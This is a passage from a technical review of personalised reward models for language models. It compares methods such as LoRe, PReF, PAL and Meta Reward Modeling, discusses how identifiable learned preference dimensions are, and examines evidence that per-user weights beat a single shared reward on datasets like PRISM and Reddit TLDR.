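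The simplex constraint rules out many mixtures of the shared rewards but doesn't generally leave only one, although Eldagla and colleagues describe a loss of identifiability as a drawback of dropping it. Suppose there are two shared rewards, R₁ and R₂, and two users with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). If 0.8R₁ + 0.2R₂ and 0.2R₁ + 0.8R₂ replace the shared rewards, the users' weights become about (0.83, 0.17) and (0.17, 0.83), which still satisfy the constraint. Each user's larger weight, if read as a share of concern, rises from 70% to about 83% even though every prediction stays the same.

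A developer could remove this freedom by assuming that each dimension has at least one user who puts all their weight on it. The shared rewards would then be those users' own rewards. This is a strong assumption about people, and noise would make it hard to identify those users.

### Putting names to learned dimensions

Researchers have tried to interpret learned dimensions after training. Shenfeld and colleagues scored all the responses in their simulated dataset and found the principal components, which are the directions in which the scores vary most. For each component, they gave GPT-4 the responses from the two extremes and asked what distinguished them. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely match two of the seven attributes used to create the users.

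Principal components solve part of the mixing problem. They would stay the same if another training run merely rotated the dimensions, but they could change if it stretched one dimension and shrank everyone's weight on it, even though the predictions would not change. Labelling was also easier than it would be with ordinary text, because GPT-4o had written the responses to display those attributes. A stricter test would give someone only the label and check whether they could tell which of two new responses scores higher.

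Eldagla and colleagues started with the names instead. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses that differed on one concept, such as confidence, and used the average difference between their embeddings as the concept's direction. They then compared each direction with the reward shared by the population. Confidence was the closest match, with a cosine of 0.077. Random directions in a space this large typically have cosines of about 0.016 in size, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But confidence accounts for only about 0.6% of the shared reward's direction, as measured by the squared cosine.

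The result also depends on which language model writes the examples. When the researchers gave two models identical instructions, the directions for the same concept sometimes differed considerably.

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |

For repetition, the directions partly reversed, although both models' texts looked correct when the researchers read them. A developer could conclude from one model's examples that users dislike repetition and from the other's that they like it. Too few examples can't explain the disagreement, because directions from two halves of one model's examples had cosines between 0.85 and 0.99. Eldagla and colleagues recommend reporting which model wrote the texts or averaging the directions from several models.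 Averaging makes most sense when the models roughly agree on a concept, because for repetition it would partly cancel two conflicting directions.

### What gives the weights a meaning

Describing dimensions in words and scoring them on fixed scales removes the most basic ambiguity. On FaST's scale from 1 to 5, a weight of 0.5 on humour means that each extra point adds 0.5 to the reward. Moving from 1 to 5 adds 2, so if two responses were otherwise equal, the user would choose the funnier one 88% of the time. Showing the user such pairs would test this prediction. The percentage still depends on how consistently the user chooses, and on whether the scorer's ratings match what the user finds funny.

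For a learned basis, an analyst can add a rule that selects one set of axes. Eldagla and colleagues suggest finding the principal axes of the users' deviations from the shared reward, then applying varimax, a standard rotation that makes each axis depend strongly on a few entries and weakly on the rest. The rule gives the same axes whichever mixture training found. But the analyst chooses the rule, and a different rule would give different axes that predict the choices equally well.

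Individual differences scaling can avoid this choice because it squares the differences between items. Let a and b be the differences between two items on its two axes. For a subject with weights (3, 1), the squared distance between the items is 3a² + b². If we describe the items by s = a + b and t = a − b instead, the same distance is

s² + t² + st.

The model has no term for the product st, so it can't use the new axes for this subject. The new axes do work for a subject with weights (1, 1), because a² + b² equals (s² + t²)/2. If all subjects had weights of (3, 1), stretching the first axis would make each subject's two weights equal, and the axes could again rotate freely. The data determine one set of axes only if, for every two dimensions, some subjects differ in the ratio of their weights. Small differences are enough in theory, but with noisy judgements they need to be large.

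A reward model doesn't square the scores, so no such term arises, and differences between users can't fix its axes. A developer could ask people which responses seem similar as well as which they prefer. The similarity judgements would supply the axes, and each user's weights on those axes would be fitted to their preferences. This would work only if people use the same axes to choose between responses as they do to judge similarity.

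## Does the split predict real people better than one reward for everyone?

The split predicts simulated users better than one shared reward does, often by a wide margin. For real people, published gains range from zero to ten percentage points, and there is good reason to doubt the ten-point figure. The experiments are easier to compare when sorted by who made the choices: simulated users whose tastes the researchers set, reward models standing in for users, or real people.

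### Simulated users

Bose and colleagues built 2,000 simulated users from PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models score eight responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. They gave each user random weights on the ten models and used the weighted average of the scores as that user's reward. Each comparison paired the user's highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. LoRe learned its dimensions from half of the users and then received nine choices from each of the others. When most users each followed a single reward model, LoRe predicted 93.3% of the new users' choices on new prompts, while one reward for everyone predicted 86.4%. When users mixed the ten models more evenly, LoRe predicted 96.1% and one reward for everyone predicted 93.1%.

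These users fit LoRe's assumptions exactly. Their rewards are weighted averages of ten shared rewards, their choices contain no noise, and none of the choices is close. The experiment shows that LoRe can recover shared dimensions and personal weights from a few answers if both exist. This is a useful check, but it doesn't test whether real people's preferences have this form. The favourable learning curves for simulated users with 13 text properties or seven attributes have the same limitation.

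Shenfeld and colleagues came closer to testing real people by having language models play the participants of PRISM. After five answers from each new user, responses personalised by PReF beat unpersonalised ones 77% of the time, and after ten answers 80%. Responses based on instructions the participants had written won only 62% of the time. But a language model judged all these responses in the participants' place, and its answers may be more consistent than theirs would be.

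### Reward models standing in for users

Barreto and colleagues used published reward models as simulated users. These models had been trained on people's choices, so their preferences were not invented for the test. Eight of them scored responses from UltraFeedback, and the ten in PersonalLLM scored responses from that dataset. In each round, the researchers trained the shared dimensions on all the models but one, then used 50 choices to fit personal weights for the remaining one. The personalised model matched or significantly beat a single reward in most rounds. It also mostly matched or beat a model that fit new weights to the single reward's own features.

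Reward models tend to agree, so before training, Barreto and colleagues removed every pair on which two or fewer of their eight models disagreed with the majority. The remaining pairs split the models five to three or four to four, so even a single reward that always gave the majority's answer would satisfy at most 62.5% of them. On ordinary data, where most pairs have a clear favourite, a single reward can score much higher.

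Barreto and colleagues expect personalisation to show a larger advantage with real users, because each reward model averages over many people and smooths out their differences. But averaging also smooths out noise, and a reward model always gives the same text the same score, so the weights have a stable pattern of preferences to capture. The experiment again recovers structure that was already present, although here it came from the models' training and the choice of pairs, not from a list of tastes.

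### People judging summaries and chatbots

Most tests on real people use one of two datasets. In Reddit TLDR, paid workers compare two summaries of a post. Forty of these workers made at least 50 comparisons each, with an average of about 4,000. PRISM records 8,011 conversations that about 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models, often on questions about values. PRISM covers many more people but has far fewer choices from each.

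Bose and colleagues split the 40 Reddit workers into 20 seen and 20 unseen, and used 50 choices from each unseen worker to adapt the model to that worker. For PRISM, they had 643 seen and 643 unseen users, with fewer than four training choices per person on average. *One Adapts to Any* later repeated both experiments with nearly the same design and added its own method, Meta Reward Modeling, which learns good starting weights for new users. The table shows how often each model predicted the choices of unseen users.

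| Data | Experiment | Single reward | LoRe | Meta Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 100 choices per seen user | Bose and colleagues | 60.0% | 66.2% | |
| Reddit, 100 choices per seen user | *One Adapts to Any* | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
| Reddit, 150 choices per seen user | Bose and colleagues | 64.3% | 66.7% | |
| Reddit, 150 choices per seen user | *One Adapts to Any* | 68.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% |
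| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | |
| PRISM | *One Adapts to Any* | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |

LoRe's lead on Reddit shrinks from 6.2 points to 2.4 with 50 more choices per seen user, mainly because the single reward improves by 4.3 points. In the smaller setting, the single reward had to fit 4,096 numbers from only 2,000 choices, so it probably overfit. In the later experiment, the single reward did better than LoRe had in the original one, and LoRe led it by less than a point. The results vary by about a point from one random split of the workers to another.

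On PRISM, with fewer than four answers per person, LoRe predicts new users as well as those it trained on, and ten points better than a single reward does. That gain would be remarkable, because personal weights didn't help simulated users with many independent tastes until they had given about ten answers. The later experiment did not reproduce the gain, and LoRe scored about a point below the single reward.

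Meta Reward Modeling beat the single reward in all three settings, by 0.7 to 1.3 points. The paper's headline results are slightly better, at 65.2% on PRISM and up to 69.8% on Reddit, and they are the ones it marks as statistically significant. But they come from a version that uses embeddings from a newer reward model, while most of the competing methods use the older one, so some of the improvement may come from the embeddings. The table uses the older embeddings throughout.

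One result from the paper favours the split. When the researchers replaced the weighted combination with a single neural network adapted to each user, accuracy for unseen PRISM users fell by 1.1 points. This suggests that adapting a few weights works better than adapting a whole network when users give few answers. The comparison doesn't measure how much the personal weights contribute, because Meta Reward Modeling also differs from the single reward in how it trains the shared part. Measuring that would require testing the same trained model with its adaptation switched off.

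### Twenty-eight volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers, who each chose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF fitted each volunteer's weights to their first 15 choices. In the other 15, one response was GPT-4o's default answer and the other was a version of it adjusted to the fitted weights. The volunteers didn't know the study had two parts. They preferred the adjusted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

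This is the most direct evidence that a few choices can lead to responses people like better. The result is more encouraging because PReF's dimensions transferred to people even though it had learned them from simulated users with simple tastes. The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent comparisons would give, which suggests that some volunteers benefited much more than others.

But the study doesn't include responses adjusted to a single reward for everyone. If most of the volunteers found GPT-4o's default answers too long, PReF would learn to shorten them for nearly everyone, and shortening them equally for all 28 could have won just as often. Adjusting some answers to another volunteer's weights would have shown how much of the 67% win rate came from using each volunteer's own weights.

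### Switching off the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues designed their model, which splits each user's weights into population weights w̄ and a deviation δ_u, for exactly this kind of check. As in the simplest version of LoRe, a matrix A computes the dimensions from a fixed embedding. Training fits A, w̄ and all the deviations at once, and adds this penalty to the usual loss:

λ_pop ‖Aᵀw̄‖² + λ_δ · (1/N) Σ_u ‖Aᵀδ_u‖².

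Here N is the number of users, Aᵀw̄ is the population reward written as 4,096 weights on the embedding, and Aᵀδ_u is user u's deviation from it in the same form. The two λs set the strength of the penalty on each part, so a researcher can restrain the deviations without restraining the population reward. The drop in accuracy after setting the deviations to zero measures how much they contributed.

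The researchers applied the model to PRISM and to Community Alignment, which has about 15,000 participants. From Community Alignment, they took 200 English-language users with at least 50 usable pairs each. The median user had 225 pairs, roughly ten times as many as in PRISM. They set aside 20% of the conversation turns for tuning the model and another 20% for testing it.

On Community Alignment, setting the deviations to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. The model was still more accurate than the ready-made reward model that supplied the embeddings (67% against 64%), so training helped, but all of the gain came from the population weights. On both datasets, a user's own fitted reward predicted that user's choices no better than the reward of another user picked at random.

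A few users could benefit even if the average gain is near zero. But if one user in twenty had gained ten points and nobody had lost any, the average would have risen by half a point, well outside the variation between runs. Small deviations that change a prediction's confidence but not which response ranks higher would not affect accuracy.

The penalty on the deviations might have been suppressing real differences between users. Tuning had set λ_δ to 10 and λ_pop to 0.01, which penalized the deviations much more heavily than the population weights. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tried nine values of λ_δ from 0 (no penalty) to 16 and found no benefit from the deviations at any of them. They also found no benefit among the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

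Finally, they trained the shared part on 140 of the users and adapted it to the other 60. The ready-made reward model predicted 63.8% of these new users' choices.

| Answers from the new user | Population weights only | After adaptation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

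Adaptation never helped on average. With few answers it probably did some harm, because the deviations fitted noise.

The population weights reflect the people and prompts in one dataset, so even a single reward for everyone may predict choices less well in another. A reward fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of the choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the ready-made model and 70.5% for a reward fitted to Community Alignment itself.

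### Could the method have missed real differences?

A model that finds no personal preferences may be bad at finding them. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues tested the model on data with known personal preferences built in. One test used the same simulated users as their comparison of signed and simplex weights. A single reward predicted 52% of these users' choices, and each user's own reward predicted 91%. Even so, the model's estimates matched only about half of the users to their own true preferences rather than someone else's.

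In the other test, they altered the embeddings of real PRISM responses. They chose a direction in the embedding, removed any existing preference along it, and added a signal that half of the users liked and half disliked. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the signal to 83% with it. Personal rewards reached 88% and a single reward 57%.

The planted signal was strong, though. Even at the weakest setting, it was half as long as the typical difference between two responses' embeddings. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, such a difference normally extends only about 1/64 of its length along a random direction, so the signal was around 32 times larger than expected by chance. The test shows that 15 pairs are enough to detect two opposed camps with a large disagreement, but not whether they are enough to detect the milder differences one might expect between real users. Eldagla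 and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have missed weaker or differently encoded preferences.

### The dispute over LoRe's result

Eldagla and colleagues also ran LoRe with its released code and report two errors. The code extracted a column from an internal layer of the ready-made reward model instead of the part that produces the reward. More seriously, it stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so the rejected text reached the language model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A reward model could then identify the chosen response by its punctuation, without learning anything about preferences.

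They report that held-out accuracy was about 98% with this error. When they formatted both responses the same way, it fell to about 59%, about the same as the ready-made reward model. They attribute the gap between the published accuracies and their own to this error, citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues.

That account is plausible but doesn't explain everything. The published accuracy on PRISM was 71%, not 98%, so the published experiment must have differed from a run of the released code. The brackets also look the same whoever made the choice, so a single reward trained on the same files could have exploited them as easily as LoRe. But Bose and colleagues report only 61% for a single reward on unseen users. Perhaps the two models used different versions of the data.

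Whatever the cause, neither later attempt reproduced the ten-point gain, and *One Adapts to Any* reached its lower figure independently. The 71% is therefore weak evidence for personal weights until someone obtains it from clean data. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun the Reddit experiments, so this doubt does not extend to those results.

Their comparison on Community Alignment suggests that overfitting also contributed to LoRe's weak results. LoRe fitted 99.5% of the training choices but predicted only 61% of new ones, three percentage points below the ready-made model. Their own model, which penalises large rewards, fitted 72.5% and predicted 67%. With only one dimension, LoRe could memorise less and nearly matched the ready-made model. Much of the difference between the two methods therefore comes from how they restrain the shared part, so it provides little evidence about personal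 weights.

### Comparisons of other personalised models

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets, two of them synthetic. The methods included one reward for everyone, a separate reward model for each user and several models that share information between users. The linear split was apparently not among them. On the synthetic data, accuracy differed by up to 36% between methods when users strongly disagreed. On Reddit TLDR, the only data from real people, all the methods but one performed about equally well. The exception showed a language model three of the user's past choices and did little better than guessing.

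The Reddit data came from the five workers who had made the most comparisons. At least one worker disagreed with the others on 49% of the pairs. But the majority's choice still matched each worker's choice between 81% and 87% of the time, which limited how much personal rewards could improve on a shared one.

Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between what a single reward can achieve and how consistent people are with themselves. The Reddit data contain no measure of consistency, but they suggest that people probably don't exceed about 0.9. If that means that a perfect personal model would be right 90% of the time, knowing the majority's choice leaves only three to nine points to gain. (The 0.9 comes from a measure of the reliability of questionnaires, so this is a rough guide.)

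The reward models in the earlier table reach about 70% on Reddit, well below what predicting the majority's choice would give. The groups of workers differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, most of the models' mistakes seem to have little to do with personal taste, and a better shared reward would probably correct more of them than personal weights could.

Kang calls the evidence for personalised methods mixed. PReF and LoRe had favourable results, but according to Kang, Rezk and colleagues (2025) found that models without personalisation often match or beat personalised ones, both in predicting choices and in the quality of the responses the models led to.

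### Four possible explanations

The obvious explanation for the PRISM results is that each person gave too few answers, and *One Adapts to Any* explains the poor results of personalised methods there in this way. This fits Community Alignment less well, because users with more than 200 pairs gained nothing there either. But there could be too little data to learn the shared half of the model. With eight dimensions, A has 32,768 entries, and Eldagla and colleagues had about 27,000 training choices from 200 people. That was enough to find a good population reward, which every choice helps to determine, but it may not have been enough to find the directions in which people differ, especially if the differences are small.

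The embeddings could also lack the relevant dimensions. LoRe, Meta Reward Modeling and the model of Eldagla and colleagues all use embeddings from the Skywork family of reward models. Skywork's developers trained these models to give everyone the same reward, which didn't require the embeddings to keep distinctions on which people's preferences cancel out. For example, if half of the users like jokes and half dislike them, humour doesn't help predict the average choice. The planted preferences can't test this explanation, because Eldagla and colleagues wrote them into the embeddings. Barreto and colleagues trained the language model behind φ on simulated people's labelled choices, but none of these experiments did so with real people's choices.

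People's choices may be too noisy for models to predict much more accurately. Dong and colleagues point out that people answer less consistently when they have no strong opinion or when the options are similar, and two chatbot responses are often similar. If people gave the same answer only 60% of the time when asked the same question again, and all pairs were equally hard, even a perfect model of each person would be right only 72% of the time. That is not far above the accuracies on PRISM and Community Alignment, so the models might already be close to the limit.

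Or people may largely agree about which response is better, at least on the questions in these datasets. A good summary of a Reddit post is accurate and covers the main points, and workers may differ little in how much they value each of these qualities. Agreement would also make the dimensions harder to learn, since Kang's theorem requires users whose weights differ in ways that affect which response is best for them.

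The Reddit results of Dong and colleagues help narrow down the possible explanations. Their separate reward models did no better than a single reward, even though the models didn't depend on shared dimensions, were fine-tuned from a general language model, and had plenty of data from each worker. Neither a shortage of answers nor Skywork's embeddings can easily explain this result, so the remaining explanations for Reddit are agreement among workers and noise in their answers. PRISM and Community Alignment could be different, because opinions about values probably vary more than opinions about summaries.

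### Tests that would tell them apart

The most useful experiment would have many people each judge the same pairs, some of them twice. Researchers could then compare how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other, without fitting a reward model.

| Main reason for the missing gain | Same person asked twice | Two people asked once each | What should improve predictions |
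|---|---|---|---|
| People agree | Mostly the same answer | Mostly the same answer | A better shared reward |
| Choices are noisy | Often different answers | Different answers about as often | Pairs with clearer differences |
| The embedding lacks dimensions | Mostly the same answer | Often different answers | Training φ on labelled choices |
| Too few answers | Mostly the same answer | Often different answers | More people or more answers from each |

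Let p be the probability that a given person picks the first response of a pair. A person asked twice gives the same answer with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaged over people, this exceeds the rate at which two randomly chosen people agree by twice the variance of p across the population. If the two rates are equal, everyone has the same p for that pair, so no personalised model can help.

Suppose half of a large population is like Ana and half is like Ben. When they compare the accurate response with the short one, p is 0.63 for one half and 0.29 for the other. If asked again, people would repeat their own answer 56% of the time, and they would agree with each other 50% of the time. A model that used each person's weights would predict their choices correctly 67% of the time, compared with 54% for a model that always picked the more popular response. Small differences in agreement, such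 as the six points here, can therefore be worth exploiting, but researchers would need many repeated questions to measure them.

Researchers can't tell from agreement rates alone whether a model is missing dimensions or has too few answers. They could test several language models on the same people's choices, training the embedding φ on those choices in some cases and keeping it fixed in others, while gradually increasing the number of answers. If accuracy keeps rising with more answers, the amount of data is limiting it. If accuracy levels off well below people's own consistency and a different φ raises it, the embedding is limiting accuracy. If no φ helps, people may have stable tastes that a fixed set of personal weights can't represent.

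Planting weaker and weaker preferences would show how small a difference the test could detect in the existing datasets. Eldagla and colleagues tried a signal at half the typical embedding difference and one eight times stronger. Repeating the test at a tenth or a fiftieth of that difference would turn their finding of no benefit into an upper limit on how much people's tastes differ along a given direction.

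Studies that do report gains should shuffle the user labels and train the model again. Each label would then cover a random collection of different people's choices, with no taste in common. If LoRe or Meta Reward Modeling still outperformed a single reward, the gain could not come from personal weights. If the gain disappeared, even a one-point gain with the real labels would be good evidence that the weights describe something about real people.

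## What goes wrong when people do not share the dimensions?

If a model predicts a person's choices badly however many answers the person gives, that person may have stable tastes that no weights on the shared dimensions can represent. The model may lack a dimension that matters to them, or they may understand one of its dimensions differently. They may want a moderate amount of something, while a weight can only express a preference for more or less of it. One dimension may matter to them only in combination with another, or their weights may change from task to task.

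### When a dimension is missing

Suppose Finn likes answers that cite a source and, other things being equal, prefers short ones. A source adds 2 to his reward and each point of brevity adds 1, but φ doesn't score sources. In every pair he judges, only one response cites a source, and it is 0.5 points less brief than the other. Its reward is higher by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so he chooses it 82% of the time. A model that scores only brevity can match those choices exactly with a weight of −3. If neither response cites a source and one is 0.5 points briefer, that model predicts that Finn will choose the briefer one 18% of the time, when he would actually choose it 62% of the time.

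Here the brevity weight includes the effect of the sources. If citing a source were unrelated to every scored dimension, all of Finn's weights would shrink instead, like those of Eva, the nurse. More answers about the same kind of pairs wouldn't help in either case. A developer could notice the problem because Finn's fitted weights would change with the mix of pairs, and the model's mistakes would have something in common.

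Shared features are most likely to fail people with rare needs, because training tends to capture common tastes. A coarse set of features can also make people look more alike than they are. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) note that an earlier study of driving preferences found similar rewards for its participants, and that telling them apart may take more expressive features. Coarse features could also explain why personal weights added nothing on some text datasets.

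### How robots detect and add missing features

Designers of robots can't list in advance everything a person might care about, so robotics researchers have developed ways to add features later. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, describe a robot arm that a person can push when it does something wrong. The robot estimates how well its known features explain the push:

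confidence ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²).

Here a is the actual push and a* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the two are nearly equal, the person was probably correcting a known feature. If a* is much smaller, they were probably responding to something else, such as the need to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. When the confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

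The person does this by guiding the arm from a position where the feature is strongest to one where it is weakest, for example from directly above the laptop to a safe distance. Each position on the path should score higher than every later one, so a path with 20 positions provides 190 comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the feature's value instead of the reward. The robot then adds the feature with a weight of zero and uses the original push to update the weight.

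In their experiments, Bobu and colleagues found that this needed less human input and generalised better than learning the whole reward with one neural network. The advantage was less clear when novices taught all the features in a simulator.

A chatbot could make a similar check. If a user gives the same answers when asked twice but the best-fitting weights still predict those answers poorly, φ probably lacks a quality that matters to the user. The user could name that quality and rank six responses by it, which gives 15 comparisons. But scoring any text on that quality would take far more examples, or a language model that can apply the user's description.

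Katz and colleagues instead learn the extra feature from ordinary choices. They asked 15 licensed drivers to pick one from each of 100 pairs of simulated car trajectories and fitted each driver's weights on four hand-written features, such as staying in lane and avoiding collisions. They then used 70 of each driver's answers to train a small neural network that supplied one more feature for that driver, and the other 30 to select the best training runs. On 75 new pairs, the extra feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the original features already predicted best.

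This is good evidence that a fixed schema can miss real differences between people, though the schema may not have left out whole aspects of driving. The network's inputs were the car's position, heading, speed and distance from the other car, and the hand-written features use much the same quantities. The speed feature, −(v − 1)², assumes that everyone's ideal speed is 1, so no weight on it can represent a driver who prefers 0.8. The network may have mainly corrected the shape of features like this one.

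*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses a neural network for the whole reward. If some features are known, the network can take them as extra inputs, so it can still learn a weighted sum of them. This avoids committing to a schema, but it doesn't produce a short list of weights that a developer could compare between people.

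### One word, several meanings

Grace considers a reply respectful when it is formal and tactful, while Hugo considers it respectful when it tells him plainly where he is wrong. If φ scores respect by how formal a reply is, Hugo's weight on that feature will probably be close to zero or negative. A developer might conclude that he doesn't care about respect, even though he may value it most.

A conflict between stated priorities and fitted weights is one warning sign. A more direct test is to have both people rate the same responses for respect. Psychometricians, who study questionnaires and tests, call the property in question measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper on giving human personality tests to language models, explains that this property holds when test items measure the same thing in different groups. Without it, comparisons between the groups aren't valid.

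Suppose people rate how well several statements describe a reply. A standard model of each rating is

rating = τ + λη + noise,

where η is how respectful the person finds the reply, λ is how strongly the statement reflects respect, and τ is a baseline. Configural invariance means that the same statements belong together in every group. Metric invariance adds that λ is the same, and scalar invariance that τ is the same too. If "the reply is frank" has a positive λ among people like Hugo and a negative one among people like Grace, metric invariance fails. If one group simply rates every reply half a point lower, only scalar invariance fails. That matters less for a reward model, which uses only differences between responses.

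*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) applied this test to a questionnaire, requiring its λ and then its τ to be equal across genders, across fields of study, and between students who were and weren't the first in their family at university. A standard measure of fit never changed by more than 0.002, within the accepted limit of 0.01, so scalar invariance held. But these students were describing their own habits, and people who agree on what such statements mean could still disagree about which replies are respectful.

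*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) is more relevant here, because its raters judged how harmful generated images were. The researchers test whether men and women differ in the severity of their ratings, and calculate rank correlations between demographic groups. A difference in severity may mean only that one group is stricter. A low rank correlation is more informative, because a group that was merely stricter would still put the images in the same order. But noise also lowers the correlation, so a developer should compare it with the correlation between two halves of the same group.

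One remedy is to break a word such as "respect" into parts that people score alike. Suppose Grace takes respect to be 80% formality and 20% frankness, while Hugo takes it to be 10% formality and 90% frankness. If both give respect a weight of 2, Grace's weights on formality and frankness are 1.6 and 0.4, and Hugo's are 0.2 and 1.8. Their disagreement about meaning is now an ordinary difference in weights. The predictions are correct, but each weight now combines how much a person cares about respect with what they mean by it. People must also agree on the parts, which is hard for a quality such as "funny".

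In *Preference elicitation with subjective features*, Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2009) learn each user's definition only as far as a good decision requires. They use minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest, given all the definitions and weights the user might still have. Suppose response P is worth 3 to Hugo if respect means formality and 2 if it means frankness, while response Q is worth 2.5 and 4. He could lose 2 with P but at most 0.5 with Q. If a loss of 0.5 is acceptable, the system can choose Q without asking what he means.

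A definition may also change while the system is learning it. In *iRULER* (2026), participants wrote their own criteria for feedback on writing and discovered flaws in them by applying them to actual texts. The paper relates its findings to "criteria drift", the tendency of evaluators to add, split and revise criteria as they judge. A user who answers a few early questions about the meaning of "respectful" may therefore want to revise those answers later.

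### Preferring a certain amount

Ines likes answers of about 200 words, so she chooses a 200-word answer over one of 100 words and over one of 300. If L is length in hundreds of words, no single weight on L can reproduce both choices.

| Length | Reward with weight 1 on L | Reward with weight −1 on L | Reward with weights 4 on L and −1 on L² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 200 words | 2 | −2 | 4 |
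| 300 words | 3 | −3 | 3 |

If Ines sees both kinds of pair equally often, the best single weight is zero, so she looks as if she doesn't care about length. We can easily find the pattern by checking separately whether she prefers the longer of two short answers and the longer of two long ones. Adding L² solves the problem, as it did for Carla and Dan. If the weights are b on L and −c on L², with c positive, her ideal length is b/(2c), which here is 200 words. The value of c measures how strongly she dislikes departures from that length.

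Ideal-point models apply this idea to every dimension at once. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that political scientists have long used such models. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) developed one called PAL for chatbots and image generators. In PAL, a neural network places responses in a space, and each user prefers responses closer to their own ideal point. PAL forms each user's point by mixing K shared prototypes with simplex weights, so a new user has only K weights to fit.

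PAL departs less from shared features than it seems to. If f(a) is the user's ideal point in the space, the reward is

−‖f(x,y) − f(a)‖² = 2f(a) · f(x,y) − ‖f(x,y)‖² − ‖f(a)‖².

As in Carla and Dan's case, the last term cancels. This leaves a weighted sum of shared scores, with one extra dimension, ‖f(x,y)‖², on which everyone has a weight of −1. A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt and measures closeness by a dot product. That version has the form w_u · φ(x,y) directly, with one dimension for each prototype.

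Chen and colleagues tested PAL on the Reddit summaries. With 1, 5 and 10 prototypes, it predicted 59.3%, 59.7% and 59.5% of new choices by workers in the training data, so different ideal points added almost nothing. When they gave two groups of simulated users opposite tastes for colour filters on images, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy and a single reward reached 75.4%. They argue that common datasets contain little disagreement because raters had to follow strict rules. The organisers of the Reddit dataset also kept only workers who agreed well enough with the project's own researchers. This supports the explanation that personal rewards gave weak results on Reddit because the workers agreed with one another.

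Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PREFDISCO*, store the preferred level explicitly. For each relevant attribute, a user's profile contains a preferred value v, such as "low jargon", and a weight w for its importance. The score of a response is

Σ w_j g_j(response, v_j),

where g_j is a grade of up to 5 for how well the response matches the preferred value. This separates what a person wants from how much they care, whereas a single signed weight combines the two. It also doubles the number of things to learn about each attribute.

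### When one dimension depends on another

A user may value warmth only in correct answers. If warmth adds 2 to the value of a correct answer, this user picks the warmer of two correct answers 88% of the time and the warmer of two wrong answers 50% of the time. A weighted sum must predict the same percentage for both kinds of pair. If the user sees equally many of each, the best-fitting weight on warmth is about 0.8, which predicts 69%.

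When the value of warmth depends on whether an answer is correct, preferences break the independence condition that additive models rely on. A developer can detect this by fitting the weight on warmth separately for correct and wrong answers, and can fix it by adding the product of correctness and warmth as a new dimension. If nearly everyone values warmth only in correct answers, φ can score "warmth, if correct" in place of warmth, and no user needs an extra weight. A second weight is necessary only if some people also want warmth in wrong answers.

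Li and colleagues use a shared rule of this kind, which requires a response to be correct and, subject to that, to match the user's preferences as well as possible. Their results show why correctness needs separate protection. When they gave 21 language models the full preference profiles of simulated users, average accuracy on ten sets of questions fell from 65.2% to 61.8%.

### When the weights change with the task

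In an example from the same paper, Alice wants technical terms when she asks a medical question to prepare for an exam, but plain words when she asks it in an emergency. If her weight on jargon is 2 for exam preparation and −2 for emergencies, and half her answers come from each, her fitted weight is zero and the model would treat her as indifferent to jargon. Fitting separate weights to each kind of task and testing them on new choices would reveal the difference.

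Fixed user weights can handle some of these changes, because φ can score jargon differently when the prompt describes an emergency. But Alice may ask the same question in the same words both times, so φ needs to know the situation as well as the text. A developer could also let the weights shift with the task:

w_{u,t} = w̄ + δ_u + γ_t,

where γ_t is a change in weights that everyone makes for task t. All users' choices help to estimate γ_t, so Alice doesn't have to supply extra answers. If her own reaction to emergencies is unusual, she needs a separate set of weights for them.

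Li and colleagues take this furthest by creating a new profile for every combination of person and problem, with only the attributes that matter for that problem. The profile fits the situation, but the system has to discover it each time. Their models could ask each simulated user up to five questions but asked only about 1.5 on average. In 29% of the 210 combinations of model and question set, the resulting answers matched the user's preferences worse than generic answers did. It may also be unclear which attributes matter. Three people who judged this for 20 situations agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

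Preferences can also change over time. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026) adapts the criteria for what an assistant should remember about each of 20 artificial personas. The personal criteria lowered performance by 4.4 points for personas whose preferences changed quickly and who used the assistant often. The researchers suggest that these preferences may have changed faster than reliable evidence about them accumulated. This is weak evidence because the 20 personas were split into four groups, but the same explanation would apply equally to user weights.

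### A separate rubric for each user

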